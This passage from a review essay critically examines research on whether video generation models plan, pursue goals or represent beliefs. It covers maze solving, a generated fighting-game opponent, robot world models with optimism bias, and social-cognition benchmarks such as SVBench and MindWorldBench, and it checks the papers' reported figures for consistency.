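However, the prediction that minimizes the training loss is an average over possible videos, so early estimates should show several routes at once, and the extra routes should fade as the noise decreases. These estimates would look the same even if the network never compared routes.

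Wang and colleagues reply that ordinary blur has no clear structure, whereas these candidates are coherent and suit the task. This is a good argument against the traces being just an image defect, but a weaker one against the averaging explanation, because an average of complete routes is also made up of coherent routes.

Their other argument is that more candidates appear in a version of Wan2.2 fine-tuned on a large set of reasoning videos than in ordinary video models. But averaging would also produce this difference. An ordinary model has learned from footage in which almost anything might follow a picture of a maze, such as a camera movement or a figure standing still, so the average of those continuations is a blur. After fine-tuning on solved puzzles, most of the continuations the model has learned are attempts at a solution, so their average looks like a set of candidate solutions.

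### Erasing a step and erasing a frame

Wang and colleagues also tried to show by experiment that the denoising steps matter more than the frames. When they replaced every frame with random noise at one denoising step, the fine-tuned model's overall score on VBVR-Bench, a collection of many kinds of visual puzzle, fell from 0.685 to below 0.3. The score fell much less when they replaced a single frame with noise at every step. It covers all the puzzles and is not a success rate for mazes. On the same benchmark, people score 0.974, Sora 2 scores 0.546 and the original Wan2.2 scores 0.371.

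Replacing all the frames does much more damage than losing one. In a video of about 100 frames, neighbouring frames contain nearly the same information, so the model can restore a missing frame from those on either side. Replacing all the frames destroys everything the model has produced so far, because it passes only the noisy video from one step to the next. That would disrupt any denoising model, whether or not it was searching for a solution.

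In two more informative experiments, the same team cut the number of frames from about 100 to 17 and to 5. The score dropped only from 0.685 to 0.663 with 17 frames, and to 0.619 with 5. If the model worked through a problem one frame at a time, removing most of the frames should have lowered the score more. This result and Nano Banana's success on rectangular mazes both support Wang and colleagues' criticism of the chain of frames.

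The other experiment is a problem for Wang and colleagues' own theory. They combined the fine-tuned model with a method that reduces the number of denoising steps from 50 to 4, and it still scored 0.605. If the model needed dozens of steps to search for a route, the score should have fallen further. Part of the drop may also have another cause, because the combination applied the fine-tuning at only half strength. Wang and colleagues could reply that each of the four steps may accomplish as much as many of the original ones, since the faster model had learned to imitate the slower one.

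### When is the route fixed?

The two studies seem to disagree about when the model settles on a solution. Newman and colleagues found that the route was mostly settled by step 5 of 40. Wang and colleagues found several candidates in the early steps, and say the model reaches its conclusion in the middle of the process. Their strongest evidence is that noise did the most damage around steps 20 to 30.

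Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. An estimate with a similarity of 0.93 could still contain two overlapping routes, like those Wang and colleagues saw. The step where noise does the most damage is also different from the step where the route is settled. Noise at step 5 may do less harm because the model still has time to produce another route, even if the original one was already settled.

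The models and tasks differed as well. Newman and colleagues used the ordinary Wan2.2 and got their 93% on tiny grids. On their larger grids, screening worked better at step 10 or 15 than at step 5, which suggests that longer routes settle later. Wang and colleagues mainly studied the fine-tuned version on many kinds of puzzles.

An early decision is in any case what one would expect from denoising alone. Newman and colleagues used a common setting that concentrates the steps at high noise levels. Under the usual formula for it, the noise level t is still 0.972 after 5 of the 40 steps and 0.938 after 10. In the earlier example with a single number, an input that noisy would reveal almost nothing about the route. But a video consists of a great many numbers, and weak evidence from each of them adds up. Suppose that two equally likely routes differ in N numbers, each of which is +1 for one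 route and −1 for the other. An ideal denoiser then favours the route that the finished video will show with probability

Φ(√N · (1 − t) / t)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For N = 1,000, this comes to 82% at step 5 and 98% at step 10. The value of N is arbitrary, but 1,000 is small for a compressed video with about 131,000 positions. Newman and colleagues cite research on image generators that shows the same pattern, with the overall layout settled in the first steps and the details later.

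Early commitment is therefore not evidence for or against planning. The formula gives the odds between two routes to which the model already assigns some probability. It doesn't explain how the model assigns probability to open routes but not to blocked ones in a maze it wasn't trained on, and any planning would have to happen in that step.

If the model is searching and later steps check the candidate routes against the walls, those steps should also often correct wrong routes and seldom spoil right ones. Averaging doesn't predict this. Wang and colleagues give examples of such corrections, including a bouncing ball whose four possible end points narrow down to the correct one. But they selected these examples and don't report how often correct answers become wrong.

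Newman and colleagues' screening results provide some evidence that, at least in the ordinary Wan2.2, a seed that starts on a bad route through a maze usually stays on it. Given one seed that would succeed and one that would fail, the program's early score ranked them correctly between 85% and 95% of the time, depending on the size of the grid. The early score could not have been this accurate if later steps often rescued bad routes.

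## Do generated characters and robots pursue ends or replay usual outcomes?

In the maze experiments, the prompt told the model where the figure should go, but a model of a fighting game can learn to draw an opponent whose moves nobody specifies. If that opponent blocks and hits back at the right moments, the model must have learned something about how people fight. It may have learned what fighters are trying to do, or only what they usually do next.

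### An opponent that nobody controls

Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *COMBAT*, trained a denoising model with 1.2 billion parameters on 1,000 rounds of Tekken 3, a game in which two characters fight until one runs out of health. The rounds totalled about seven hours, or 1.2 million frames, and the two players won about equally often. The model received recent frames and the state of Player 1's eight buttons, but not the state of Player 2's buttons, which the team had also recorded. It generated each new frame from at most 128 earlier ones, which cover a few seconds of a roughly 25-second round.

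To predict the next frame, the model has to allow for what Player 2 might do. If b stands for Player 2's move, then

p(next frame | past, Player 1's buttons) = sum over b of p(b | past, Player 1's buttons) · p(next frame | b, past, Player 1's buttons)

This is the earlier sum over goals, but taken over moves instead. Agarwal and colleagues call the first factor Player 2's policy and argue that the model must infer it. But a list of how often people kick in each situation would also be a policy in this sense, so a model can have a policy without representing what Player 2 is trying to achieve.

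Agarwal and colleagues report that Player 2 blocks, counterattacks and strings hits together. They call this behaviour emergent because nobody supervised it, but "unlabelled" would be more accurate. The model trained on seven hours of footage that shows a second fighter in action throughout, so it had many examples to imitate.

### Counting punches

To measure Player 2's behaviour, annotators counted punches and kicks in real and generated clips. Agarwal and colleagues then divided the number of attacks in the generated clips by the number in the real clips, and did the same for the ratio of punches to kicks. A score of 1 means the generated clips match human play on that measure.

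| Training step | Attacks, relative to human play | Punches per kick, relative to human play |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.87 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 3.90 |
| 1,500 | 1.90 | 1.79 |
| 2,000 | 1.79 | 1.47 |

At step 2,000, the model's Player 2 throws about 21 punches for every 10 a human Player 2 throws in the same time, and about 15 kicks for every 10. Agarwal and colleagues describe the final stages of training as stable and human-like, but they also report that the match with human play got worse after step 2,000. At no step are the punch and kick rates both close to the human rates.

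A more serious problem is that neither score depends on what Player 1 does. A Player 2 who punched and kicked the air at random could score 1 on both. The scores also leave out blocks, so the claim that Player 2 defends itself rests on the team's own observations. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the damage per frame and the average health over a round were similar to those in real play. This suggests hits land about as often and do about as much damage as in real play, but not that either fighter chose its moves for a reason.

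None of this shows that Player 2 tries to win. Agarwal and colleagues leave it to future work to train the model with reinforcement learning to win more often. Counting wins wouldn't settle the question either. The real players were presumably all trying to win, but they were evenly matched, so a model that imitated them perfectly would have Player 2 win about half the time.

### The missing experiment

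Another problem is that the model could infer Player 2's attacks from the recorded buttons. For the image-quality comparison, it received the buttons that a person had pressed as Player 1 in a real fight, while responding to the real Player 2. If Player 1 blocks, an attack is probably coming, so the model could use Player 1's reactions to time Player 2's attacks. If the annotators' clips were made the same way, some of Player 2's apparent skill could also come from Player 1's recorded reactions.

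Researchers could settle this by stopping the fight at one frame, changing only Player 1's next move, and generating perhaps 100 continuations of each version from different seeds. Player 1 might throw a high punch, throw a low kick or do nothing. Because the researchers choose the move, it contains no information about what the original Player 2 did. Player 2 is responding to Player 1 if it mostly stands to block the punch and crouches to block the kick, but not if its replies have the same frequencies in all three versions.

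Crouching to block a low kick could still be a reflex copied from the footage. To test more directly whether Player 2 is trying to win, researchers could also change the health bars with a few seconds left. The fighter with more health wins when time runs out, so Player 2 has to attack if behind but can keep blocking if ahead. The model might have copied this too, but probably only a few of its 1,000 rounds ended by running out of time.

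Tests like these are also needed because a video can look good even when its characters have become less responsive. Agarwal and colleagues made a faster version of the model that needs only four denoising steps. It kept much of the visual quality, but they report that its fighters attacked less and responded less.

### Characters with explicit rules

Other teams have since treated implicit behaviour as a weakness to fix. In *WorldMind*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite COMBAT as an example of such behaviour and argue that characters respond poorly when a single generator has to recognise the situation, choose a response and draw it, all at once.

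Their own system, which controls the boss in a fighting game, splits these jobs. One network uses the generated frames to estimate the distance and angle between the boss and the player, and a log records which of the boss's skills are ready to use. A small language model, Gemma-4-E2B, then picks the boss's next move, and a fine-tuned Wan2.2-5B generates the frames that show it.

Deng and colleagues compared this system with two others built on the same Wan model. One left the boss's behaviour to the video generator, and the other took the boss's moves from outside the model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged one-minute fights, in each of which the boss made 12 decisions.

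| How the boss's moves arise | Valid moves (GPT / Gemini) | Coherence of the fight, 0–5 (GPT / Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| From the video generator | 63.6% / 70.6% | 3.28 / 3.20 |
| Specified from outside | 63.6% / 70.9% | 3.22 / 3.17 |
| Chosen by the language model | 74.0% / 77.6% | 3.85 / 4.00 |

The implicit boss made fewer suitable moves than WorldMind's boss, and its fight was less coherent. But it did as well as the boss whose moves came from outside, and the judges accepted about two-thirds of its decisions. That result is hard to judge because the comparison doesn't include a boss that picks at random from its available skills.

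WorldMind's advantage comes from Gemma's decisions, so it isn't evidence of what Wan learned from video. However, Deng and colleagues gave Gemma the kind of test that COMBAT lacks. They replaced the names of the boss's skills with neutral labels and swapped the descriptions of what the skills do, leaving the situation unchanged. Across three games, Gemma's choice followed the description in 69% to 79% of cases and stayed with the label in 13% to 20%, so its choices depend on what a skill does.

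In *ReactiveGWM*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a video model a written rule for a character, such as to jump if a player throws a shuriken (a throwing star), and the model determines when the character reacts. They fine-tuned Wan2.2-5B separately on two fighting games, with 20,000 five-second clips of each. In their test, a character must stay inactive until the triggering event and then begin the right response, or stay inactive throughout if instructed to do nothing. This measures whether one character responds to another, which a count of punches does not.

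The characters passed in 91% of cases in Street Fighter III and 77% in Hikou no Mizu, an open-source game. When the team removed the rules from the Hikou no Mizu model, the pass rate fell to 18% according to one AI judge and 13% according to the other.

This drop shows that the full model uses the written rule. It doesn't show that characters barely react without one, because the game has nine families of rules and a do-nothing instruction, and the opening picture doesn't indicate which applies. Without the written rule, even a model that had learned every reaction perfectly would have to guess which one the test required.

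Such a rule specifies both the trigger and the response, so following it is different from pursuing an end. Testing whether a character jumps in order to dodge would require throwing the shuriken high enough that jumping puts the character in its path. A character that only follows the rule would jump anyway.

The training data may also encourage characters to react even when nothing triggers them. For Hikou no Mizu, Wang and colleagues discarded training clips in which a character had an active rule but nothing triggered it, so the model never saw such a character still waiting when a clip ended. The Street Fighter data included such clips, which may be one reason the characters did better there.

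### Robots that succeed when they should fail

Robot videos allow a sharper test, because researchers can give the model actions that ought to fail. Engineers want video models to predict what a robot's camera would record during a given series of movements, so that they can test the movements without the robot. A model with optimism bias is unreliable for this purpose because it shows the task succeeding even when the movements should make it fail.

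To measure the bias, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, took actions that work and spoiled each in one of six ways: the robot grips too weakly, lets go too early, lets the object slip while carrying it, shakes on contact, tilts its wrist or overshoots the object. They kept the opening image the same and gave the altered commands to models that accept motor commands, and a description of the flawed action to those that accept text. Vision-language models judged the late frames of each video, and their judgements matched people's more than 85% of the time on a separate sample.

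The table gives results for seven of the twelve configurations. DreamDojo is a robot model trained on large amounts of human video, and GR-1 is a humanoid robot. Yang and colleagues report how often each model resisted the bias, so the last column is 100 minus their figure.

| Model | Task completed with normal actions | Success shown with failing actions |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo-14B, further trained on GR-1 | 92% | 87.2% |
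| DreamDojo-2B, further trained on GR-1 | 92% | 76.9% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100% | 64.1% |
| Happy Horse | 96% | 43.6% |
| Wan2.2-5B | 92% | 43.6% |
| Wan2.1-14B | 58% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo-14B, without the GR-1 training | 18% | 87.2% |

In the first model, spoiling the actions made almost no difference to the outcome. With spoiled actions, Happy Horse and Wan2.2 showed success about half as often as with normal actions, which is better but still leaves many impossible successes. The two columns may come from different tests, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of how much the actions matter. Small differences between models also mean little, because each model probably had only about 40 failing cases (12.8% is 5 out of 39).

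Wan2.1's low bias rate doesn't necessarily make it reliable. Human annotators in a pilot study judged only 6.9% of its videos physically plausible, and Yang and colleagues warn that such a model may seldom produce a recognisable success. The pilot's bias rates are hard to use because the paper reports Happy Horse's rate as 62.1% in the text but 35.7% in the table.

The last row of the table is odd because a model that completed only 18% of ordinary tasks is unlikely to show success in 87% of the cases that should fail. Yang and colleagues also describe a biased video as one that still resembles the model's video for the unspoiled action. If the judges applied that description, some of the score reflects models not responding to the actions, whether or not the videos show success.

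In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used real failures instead. They recorded robots and people attempting tasks such as picking up fruit and hanging towels, gave video models the same opening picture and movements, and compared the generated outcome with the real one. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows the gripper holding it.

About 40% of the attempts in these recordings failed. On the main robot, the five models tested scored between 51 and 73 out of 100 for showing the right physical outcome in the first 30 seconds, and between 33 and 60 over the full two minutes. Duan and colleagues give no separate rate for false successes, but a model that showed every attempt succeeding would be right about 60% of the time. Four of the five models scored below that even in the first 30 seconds, so besides any optimism bias, they must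 also be missing some real successes or getting other details of the scene wrong.

### A learned goal or a usual ending?

Yang and colleagues attribute optimism bias to the training data, since robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations. They suggest that a model in effect multiplies two quantities:

p(video | picture, actions) ∝ p(video | picture) · how well the video fits the actions

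Suppose that 95% of the attempts in the training data succeed, odds of 19 to 1. If the model treats a weak grip as favouring failure by 10 to 1, the combined odds are still 1.9 to 1 for success, so about 66% of its videos of weak grips will show a successful grasp. If only half of the training attempts had succeeded, about 9% would. The bias could therefore arise because the model has memorised the usual outcome and gives too little weight to the actions.

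Further training on GR-1 recordings gives mixed evidence for this explanation. The results for DreamDojo-2B fit it, because the share of ordinary tasks the model completed rose from 14% to 92% while its rate of false success rose from 51% to 77%. The 14B version's rate of false success stayed at 87%.

Another possibility is that the model represents what the robot is trying to pick up and continues the video so that the robot gets it. Representing the goal would not be enough for this, because a robot can try to pick something up and miss, like the dog that strains for the ball. The model would also have to let the goal override the robot's actions, showing a successful pickup even when those actions would lead to a miss.

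Examining how the false success happens would help separate the two explanations. If the arm departs from its commands and corrects its path towards the fruit, the motion adapts to the target. If the arm follows its commands and the fruit moves into the gripper, the model is only producing the usual ending, much as Wan did when the gift slid towards the elf. Duan and colleagues found that every model reproduced the movement of arms or hands better than that of objects. Cosmos 3, for example, scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object. This is only weak evidence for the usual ending, because the model receives the arm's movements as input but has to predict the object's movements.

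A better test would make the goal different from the usual ending. If robots in the training data nearly always pick up a cup, researchers could show the model a robot that has reached for a sponge several times, then supply a movement that just misses the sponge. The model should then show the gripper holding the cup if it replays the usual ending, or the sponge if it favours the robot's goal.

Researchers could also train copies of one model on data with different proportions of failed attempts. If the model relies on the usual ending, a copy trained mostly on dropped objects should show drops even when the robot's actions are good. If the model favours the robot's goal, that copy should still show success. WorldOracle's training data would be a good starting point, because about 20% of the attempts in its newly collected recordings are failed or clumsy.

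### From video model to robot policy

Showing success too readily is a fault in a simulator, but it can be useful in a system that chooses actions. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, turned Wan2.1-14B into a robot controller called DreamZero. It receives an instruction, the camera's recent frames and the positions of the robot's joints, and denoises the next stretch of video together with the motor commands. Leaving out the joint positions, the task splits into two parts:

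p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) · p(actions | video, past)

The first factor covers what should happen next, and the second covers which commands would make it happen. The robot carries out commands for up to 1.6 seconds at a time. Real camera frames then replace the predicted ones so errors in the video don't build up.

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings in which people operated a two-armed robot remotely in 22 places. They tested it in new places with new objects and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. They compared it with vision-language-action models, which start from models of images and text and produce motor commands without predicting video.

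DreamZero's average progress was 62.2% on kinds of task in the training data, compared with 27.4% for the best alternative. On ten new tasks, including ironing and untying shoelaces, its average was 39.5%, compared with 16.3%. The alternatives had already trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. Full success was less common. On a second robot, which made two attempts at each of 20 new tasks, DreamZero completed nine of the 40 attempts (22.5%) and the better alternative completed five (12.5%).

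The models compared with DreamZero often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was, which looks like replaying the most common behaviour in the data. DreamZero more often did what the instruction asked, with objects and surroundings it hadn't trained on. DreamZero's motion is goal-directed at least some of the time, although the goal comes from the instruction.

Most of DreamZero's failures began with a wrong movement in the predicted video, which the robot then faithfully carried out, so the choice of what to do depends heavily on the video prediction. In another experiment that supports this, Ye and colleagues gave DreamZero further training that included 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks, with no motor commands attached. Average progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%, so footage alone can teach the system something about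 how to do a task.

DreamZero also makes the contrast between pursuing an end and replaying a usual outcome less sharp. If the model predicts the usual successful ending and a workable way to reach it from the present scene, a robot that follows the prediction will behave purposefully. The important question is whether the model can still find a workable way in a new scene. In *MiraBench*, a model that shows a false success only gets a lower score, whereas DreamZero's robot has to carry out the movement and may fail.

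These results are much weaker evidence about the original Wan2.1, which simulated agents without acting as one. Ye and colleagues retrained all the main layers of the network on people carrying out instructed tasks, so the purposeful movement may come from those 500 hours. DreamZero also differs from the comparison systems in both its pretraining and what it learns to predict, so its advantage could come from Wan's earlier training on web video or from having to predict video as well as actions during the robot training. In a smaller experiment on easy tasks, a version built on a 14B video model made 50% progress and one built on a 5B model made 21%, but this doesn't separate the benefit of earlier video training from that of size.

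Training the same network from random weights would show how much the web video contributed. Keeping Wan unchanged and training only a small component to read motor commands from its predictions would be more informative. If that robot could untie a shoelace, the original model's videos must already have contained a workable way to do it.

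## Do generated people act on what they want and believe?

People act on what they believe as well as what they want. Someone who wants their keys goes to the drawer where they think they left them, even if the keys are in a coat pocket. To show this correctly, a video generator has to keep what the person believes about the room separate from what is actually in it. Two benchmarks, SVBench and MindWorldBench, test how generated people behave when the prompt doesn't say what they should do.

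### Psychology experiments as prompts

*SVBench* used AI agents to turn thirty classic experiments from developmental and social psychology into short scene descriptions containing only what a camera could record. One agent wrote each scene, and another removed phrases such as "feels sad" or "decides to help" and sent the scene back if it gave away the expected outcome. In one scene, a girl is crying on a park bench next to a dropped ice cream cone, with a woman sitting at the other end. The expected outcome is that the woman notices the girl and comforts her.

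The main test uses the fifteen experiments that fit into a clip of five to ten seconds. Each experiment has nine prompts, three at each of three levels of difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered five yes-or-no questions about each video: whether the behaviour from the original experiment occurs, whether the video follows the prompt, whether the people act coherently, whether gaze and gestures are clear, and whether the video is visually stable. The score is the percentage of yes answers.

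The first two columns of the table are the tasks on goal-directed action. Detour reaching requires a person to go round a barrier to get an object, and tool selection requires them to choose a suitable tool. The next four columns are simple averages of the task scores in each dimension. The column after that is a single task, in which a person has to consider what someone else can see to help them.

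| Model | Detour reaching | Tool selection | Joint attention | Coordination | Emotion and helping | Social norms | Helping by perspective | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 Pro | 69% | 85% | 77% | 86% | 85% | 74% | 84% | 80% |
| Veo 3.1 | 63% | 85% | 78% | 75% | 78% | 68% | 53% | 72% |
| Hailuo 02 | 51% | 55% | 55% | 43% | 68% | 61% | 42% | 56% |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 49% | 45% | 49% | 54% | 61% | 54% | 42% | 52% |
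| Wan2.2 | 42% | 58% | 48% | 56% | 57% | 36% | 33% | 48% |
| LongCat-Video | 29% | 29% | 44% | 46% | 47% | 25% | 40% | 39% |
| HunyuanVideo | 31% | 18% | 39% | 27% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 31% |
| LTX-1.0 | 17% | 30% | 27% | 29% | 29% | 31% | 18% | 28% |

Sora and Veo did best in most tasks, but only two of the five questions are about whether people behave as they should. A stable video that follows the prompt and has clear gestures scores 60% even if nobody goes round the barrier. Veo's 63% for detour reaching is barely above that. Its 85% for tool selection is better evidence that the people it generates behave as they should, because Veo had to pass more than 60% of the behaviour questions to reach that score.

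The scores also come from very few videos. Most of the detour scores are multiples of 1/35, which fits seven videos with five questions each, not the nine videos the team planned. Sora's lead over Veo on the detour task comes from two yes answers.

A model could also pass by generating the most common ending. In most footage of a crying child with an adult nearby, the adult probably goes to help, so a model could generate this ending without any information about what the woman wants. SVBench has no matching scene in which the girl is laughing, or in which someone reaches for the same object with no barrier in the way. Without these comparisons, we can't tell from the scores whether the behaviour depends on the person's situation.

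Some prompts also come close to stating the answer. In the easy version of the ice cream scene, the woman is already kneeling in front of the girl with open arms, and the expected outcome is a hug or some comforting words. Hints like this helped the weaker closed models. Kling scored 58% on easy prompts and 45% on hard ones. But Sora scored lowest on easy prompts, with 74%, compared with 85% on medium ones and 79% on hard ones. The team suggests that stronger models can do without hints, and that extra details are hard to fit into a short clip. The second reason alone could explain the result, since a video loses marks for every kind of detail it gets wrong.

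People who rated 160 of the videos were more lenient than Gemini about gestures and stability, but stricter on the two questions about behaviour. The published scores therefore probably overstate how well the models do on those two questions, which matter most here.

### What SVBench's claim about belief rests on

The conference abstract of *SVBench* claims that modern models "systematically fail" in belief reasoning, among other things, but none of the fifteen tasks in the main test is about mental states.

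The best-known test of this ability is the Sally-Anne task. In the version described in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Sally leaves a sandwich on a table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. The right answer is that Sally will look on the table, because she still believes the sandwich is there. SVBench excludes this task and four similar ones because their stories take too long for a short clip.

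*SVBench* ran these tests on three models that can generate 30-second videos: LongLive, Self-Forcing and Skyreels-v2. According to the supplement, each model was given one scene per task, at three levels of difficulty. On the Sally-Anne task the models scored 33%, 40% and 7%, or five, six and one yes answers out of 15. Sora and Veo were not tested, so the paper has no support for its conclusion that even the strongest models systematically fail at inferences about belief.

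The team's example of a failure is also hard to interpret. The prompt describes a woman who puts a toy mouse in a blue shoe box and leaves the room. A girl moves the toy to a red bag, and the woman comes back to get it. In LongLive's video, the woman never leaves and the toy stays in the box, so she has no false belief to act on. The video shows only that the model couldn't follow the story. A model could also appear to succeed for the wrong reason. If it failed to move the toy but showed the woman going to the blue box, she would appear to be acting on a false belief.

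Researchers could avoid both problems by filming the first part of the story and having a model generate only what happens after the woman returns.

The abstract of a later version of the paper is milder. It mentions a gap between surface plausibility and deeper social reasoning, but keeps the conclusion about belief. The conference abstract also listed joint attention and prosocial inference (working out when to help or comfort someone) among the systematic failures, although Sora averaged 77% and 85% on those dimensions.

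### A stated belief and no stated action

In MindWorldBench, Li and colleagues avoided the need for a long story by stating the mental state (a perception, belief or desire) in the prompt, while the picture shows the actual scene. Each of the 372 pictures has two prompts that differ only in the mental state. Each case comes with two candidate actions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the video showed the action that fits the stated mental state.

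Li and colleagues write the path from the mental state to the video as a chain:

p(video | picture, mental state) = p(intention | mental state) · p(action | intention) · p(video | picture, action)

This is only one term in a sum over all possible intentions and actions, but it helps show where a video can go wrong. The first two factors concern the person's psychology and the third concerns drawing, so a model can predict exactly what the person will do and still draw it badly.

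| Model | Visual quality (1–5) | Right action | Scene stays consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 3.8 | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Kling V3 | 4.1 | 47.2% | 66.3% |
| Wan2.6 | 4.2 | 39.0% | 59.9% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 4.3 | 29.3% | 52.9% |
| Wan2.2 | 4.4 | 28.7% | 54.0% |
| CogVideoX | 3.9 | 27.7% | 54.2% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 4.4 | 23.0% | 68.3% |
| LongCat-Video | 4.4 | 22.2% | 65.1% |
| Runway Gen-4 | 4.0 | 18.6% | 49.4% |
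| Hailuo 2.3 | 3.8 | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| LTX-2.3 | 4.3 | 11.9% | 58.7% |

The videos all look fairly good, but the share with the right action varies by a factor of five between models. Veo has the highest accuracy and ties for the lowest visual quality. Larger models aren't always more accurate either. CogVideoX, with 5 billion parameters, is more than twice as accurate as LTX-2.3, which has 22 billion, the most of any model whose size the paper gives. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) also found that convincing videos often fail on dynamics and causality. Its roughly 400 cases include social interaction, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason*, but most test other things.

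### Omniscient bias

Li and colleagues blame many of the failures on omniscient bias, a video model's tendency to make characters act on the true state of the scene rather than on what they believe. In their example, a man believes an object is in a box that is actually empty. He should open that box, but a model with omniscient bias sends him to the object's real location, which he has no way of knowing.

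Ordinary footage probably encourages this. People usually know where their things are, so an object's actual location predicts where someone will go almost as well as their belief about it does. A model that learned to use only the actual location would lose little accuracy during training. Optimism bias may arise similarly, from robot recordings in which most attempts succeed.

Omniscient bias is compatible with a goal representation. A model that sends the man straight to the object may well represent what he wants but not what he believes. It may also just move people towards the most conspicuous object in the picture. The false-belief example is consistent with both explanations.

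Li and colleagues give no figure for how often models show the bias, and their results suggest that it isn't the main reason for the low scores. If one prompt gives the man a true belief and the other a false one, a model that always shows him acting on the facts, whatever he believes, gets only the first right and scores 50%. Ten of the eleven models scored less than that overall. Veo, the exception, showed the right action for 58.3% of the belief prompts, 58.6% of the perception prompts and 61.6% of the desire prompts. If its errors came mostly from confusing belief with reality, it should have scored much higher on the desire prompts, which depend on what the person wants.

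### Getting both prompts right

The two prompts for each picture form a counterfactual pair. Suppose that a model ignores the mental state. It shows the first candidate action with some probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, whichever prompt it receives. Its average accuracy is then

(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 50%

whatever p is. The probability that it gets both prompts right is p(1 − p). This is zero if the model always shows the same action, and it can never be more than 25%, which is the value at p = 0.5. A model that gets clearly more than a quarter of the pairs right must therefore be using the mental state in some way.

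Three models appear to pass this test easily. Li and colleagues report that Veo got both prompts right in 54.2% of pairs, Wan2.6 in 51.1% and Kling in 50.0%, compared with only 8.3% for LTX-2.3.

These figures don't fit the overall results. Wan2.6 gets both prompts right in 51.1% of pairs, so it must show the right action in at least 51.1% of the videos, but its reported overall accuracy is 39.0%. Kling has the same problem on a smaller scale. LTX-2.3 gets both prompts right in 8.3% of pairs and neither in 47.9%, which leaves 43.8% with one right. Its overall accuracy should therefore be 8.3 + 43.8/2, or about 30%, but the reported figure is 11.9%.

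The pair results must therefore come from a different set of videos. Veo's 54.2% isn't possible with 372 pairs, because 201 successes would give 54.0% and 202 would give 54.3%. All the figures fit a sample of about 48 pairs, with 26 successes for Veo, 24 each for Wan2.6 and Kling, and 4 for LTX-2.3. Li and colleagues don't explain how they chose these pairs.

If the team chose the pairs at random, the results are still good evidence that the three leading models use the mental state, because a model that ignored it would get at most 12 of 48 right on average. But the sample is too small to rank the three. If the team chose pairs in which the action was easy to see, the results apply only to such pairs.

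Veo's overall accuracy also suggests that it uses the mental state, and this evidence doesn't depend on the pairs. Veo got 59.5% of 744 videos right, which is too far above 50% to be luck. The other ten models scored below 50%, so their overall accuracy can't show whether they use the mental state.

Another of the paper's breakdowns has a similar inconsistency. In it, 34.8% of Wan2.2's videos had both the right action and a consistent scene, but in the main results only 28.7% had the right action.

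A model can use a mental state described in the prompt without understanding much about belief. If the prompt says that a man thinks his keys are in the red box, a model that moves people towards any object the prompt names will correctly show him going to the box.

### Wrong action or no action?

A model that ignored the mental state but always showed one of the two candidate actions would score about 50%, so a much lower score usually means that many videos show neither. LTX-2.3 would get its 11.9% if it showed a candidate action in about 24% of its videos and chose between the two at random. Li and colleagues measured how often the models produced a relevant action, and they acknowledge that a video without one doesn't prove that the model failed to reason, but they still count such videos as failures in their main accuracy figure.

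Doing nothing can even be a sensible continuation. The clips last five to eight seconds, and a person who wants something may well stand and think for that long. Without an instruction to show an action, a model trained on ordinary footage won't necessarily generate one that soon.

Inaction may also raise a model's scene consistency score, because a scene is easy to preserve when nothing happens in it. HunyuanVideo-1.5 has the highest consistency score but showed the right action in only 23.0% of its videos.

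Errors by the judge, Gemini, matter most for the lowest scores. Ten people rated 100 of the videos, and Gemini agreed with the majority on whether the action was right in 92% of cases. If its mistakes are equally likely in both directions, a model that never showed the right action would still score 8%. Correcting for this would lower LTX-2.3's score from 11.9% to about 5% and raise Veo's from 59.5% to about 61%.

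Gemini also identified the mental state and the candidate actions before it scored each video. A judge that knows what to look for may see it in an ambiguous movement, as Heider and Simmel's viewers may have done when told to treat the shapes as people. Li and colleagues don't report the agreement separately for each model. Separate figures would be especially useful for Veo, because Google makes both Veo and Gemini.

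### The language model in front of the video model

MindWorldBench's prompts state the belief or desire in words, so a model can succeed without having learned anything about beliefs from video. A language model that rewrites the prompt may even do all the reasoning, as it probably did when Veo solved a simple Sudoku.

*Thinking with Video* (2025) measured how large this effect can be using Wan 2.5, which allows prompt rewriting to be turned off. The researchers gave the model written questions with the rewriter on and off, then checked the answers in the last frame.

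| Questions | Rewriter on | Rewriter off |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 78.4% | 0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.1% | 0% |
| Questions with pictures (MMMU) | 47.0% | 2.0% |

The rewriter had turned the questions into worked solutions, and the video generator only had to draw them. Sora 2 has no such setting, but the same researchers examined 115 of its correct answers by hand. The written working was completely correct in only 14% of these and unreadable or wrong in 43%, which suggests that those answers also came from outside the video.

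A rewriter could treat a belief in the same way, turning "he thinks his keys are in the blue box" into "he walks to the blue box and opens it" and giving the video generator a plain instruction to follow. Li and colleagues don't mention prompt rewriting when they describe the experiment. Veo and Kling, the two most accurate models, are commercial products that outsiders can't inspect, but so are Gen-4 and Hailuo, which were among the least accurate. Rewriting may also have a smaller effect on everyday scenes than on maths, which a video generator has little chance of doing by itself.

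SVBench has the same weakness. Its prompts leave out the expected outcomes, but a prompt rewriter could put them back. Given the scene with the crying girl, it might well add that the woman goes over to comfort her.

*Mental World Modeling* offers some support for Li and colleagues' view that future systems need to model mental states. It found that representing these states explicitly was essential for predicting people's decisions, but the eight systems it tested were based on language models, not video generators. Adding a component that represents mental states would probably raise a video generator's score on MindWorldBench, but the improvement wouldn't come from anything the generator had learned from video.

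## Is goal information inside the network, and does it steer the video?

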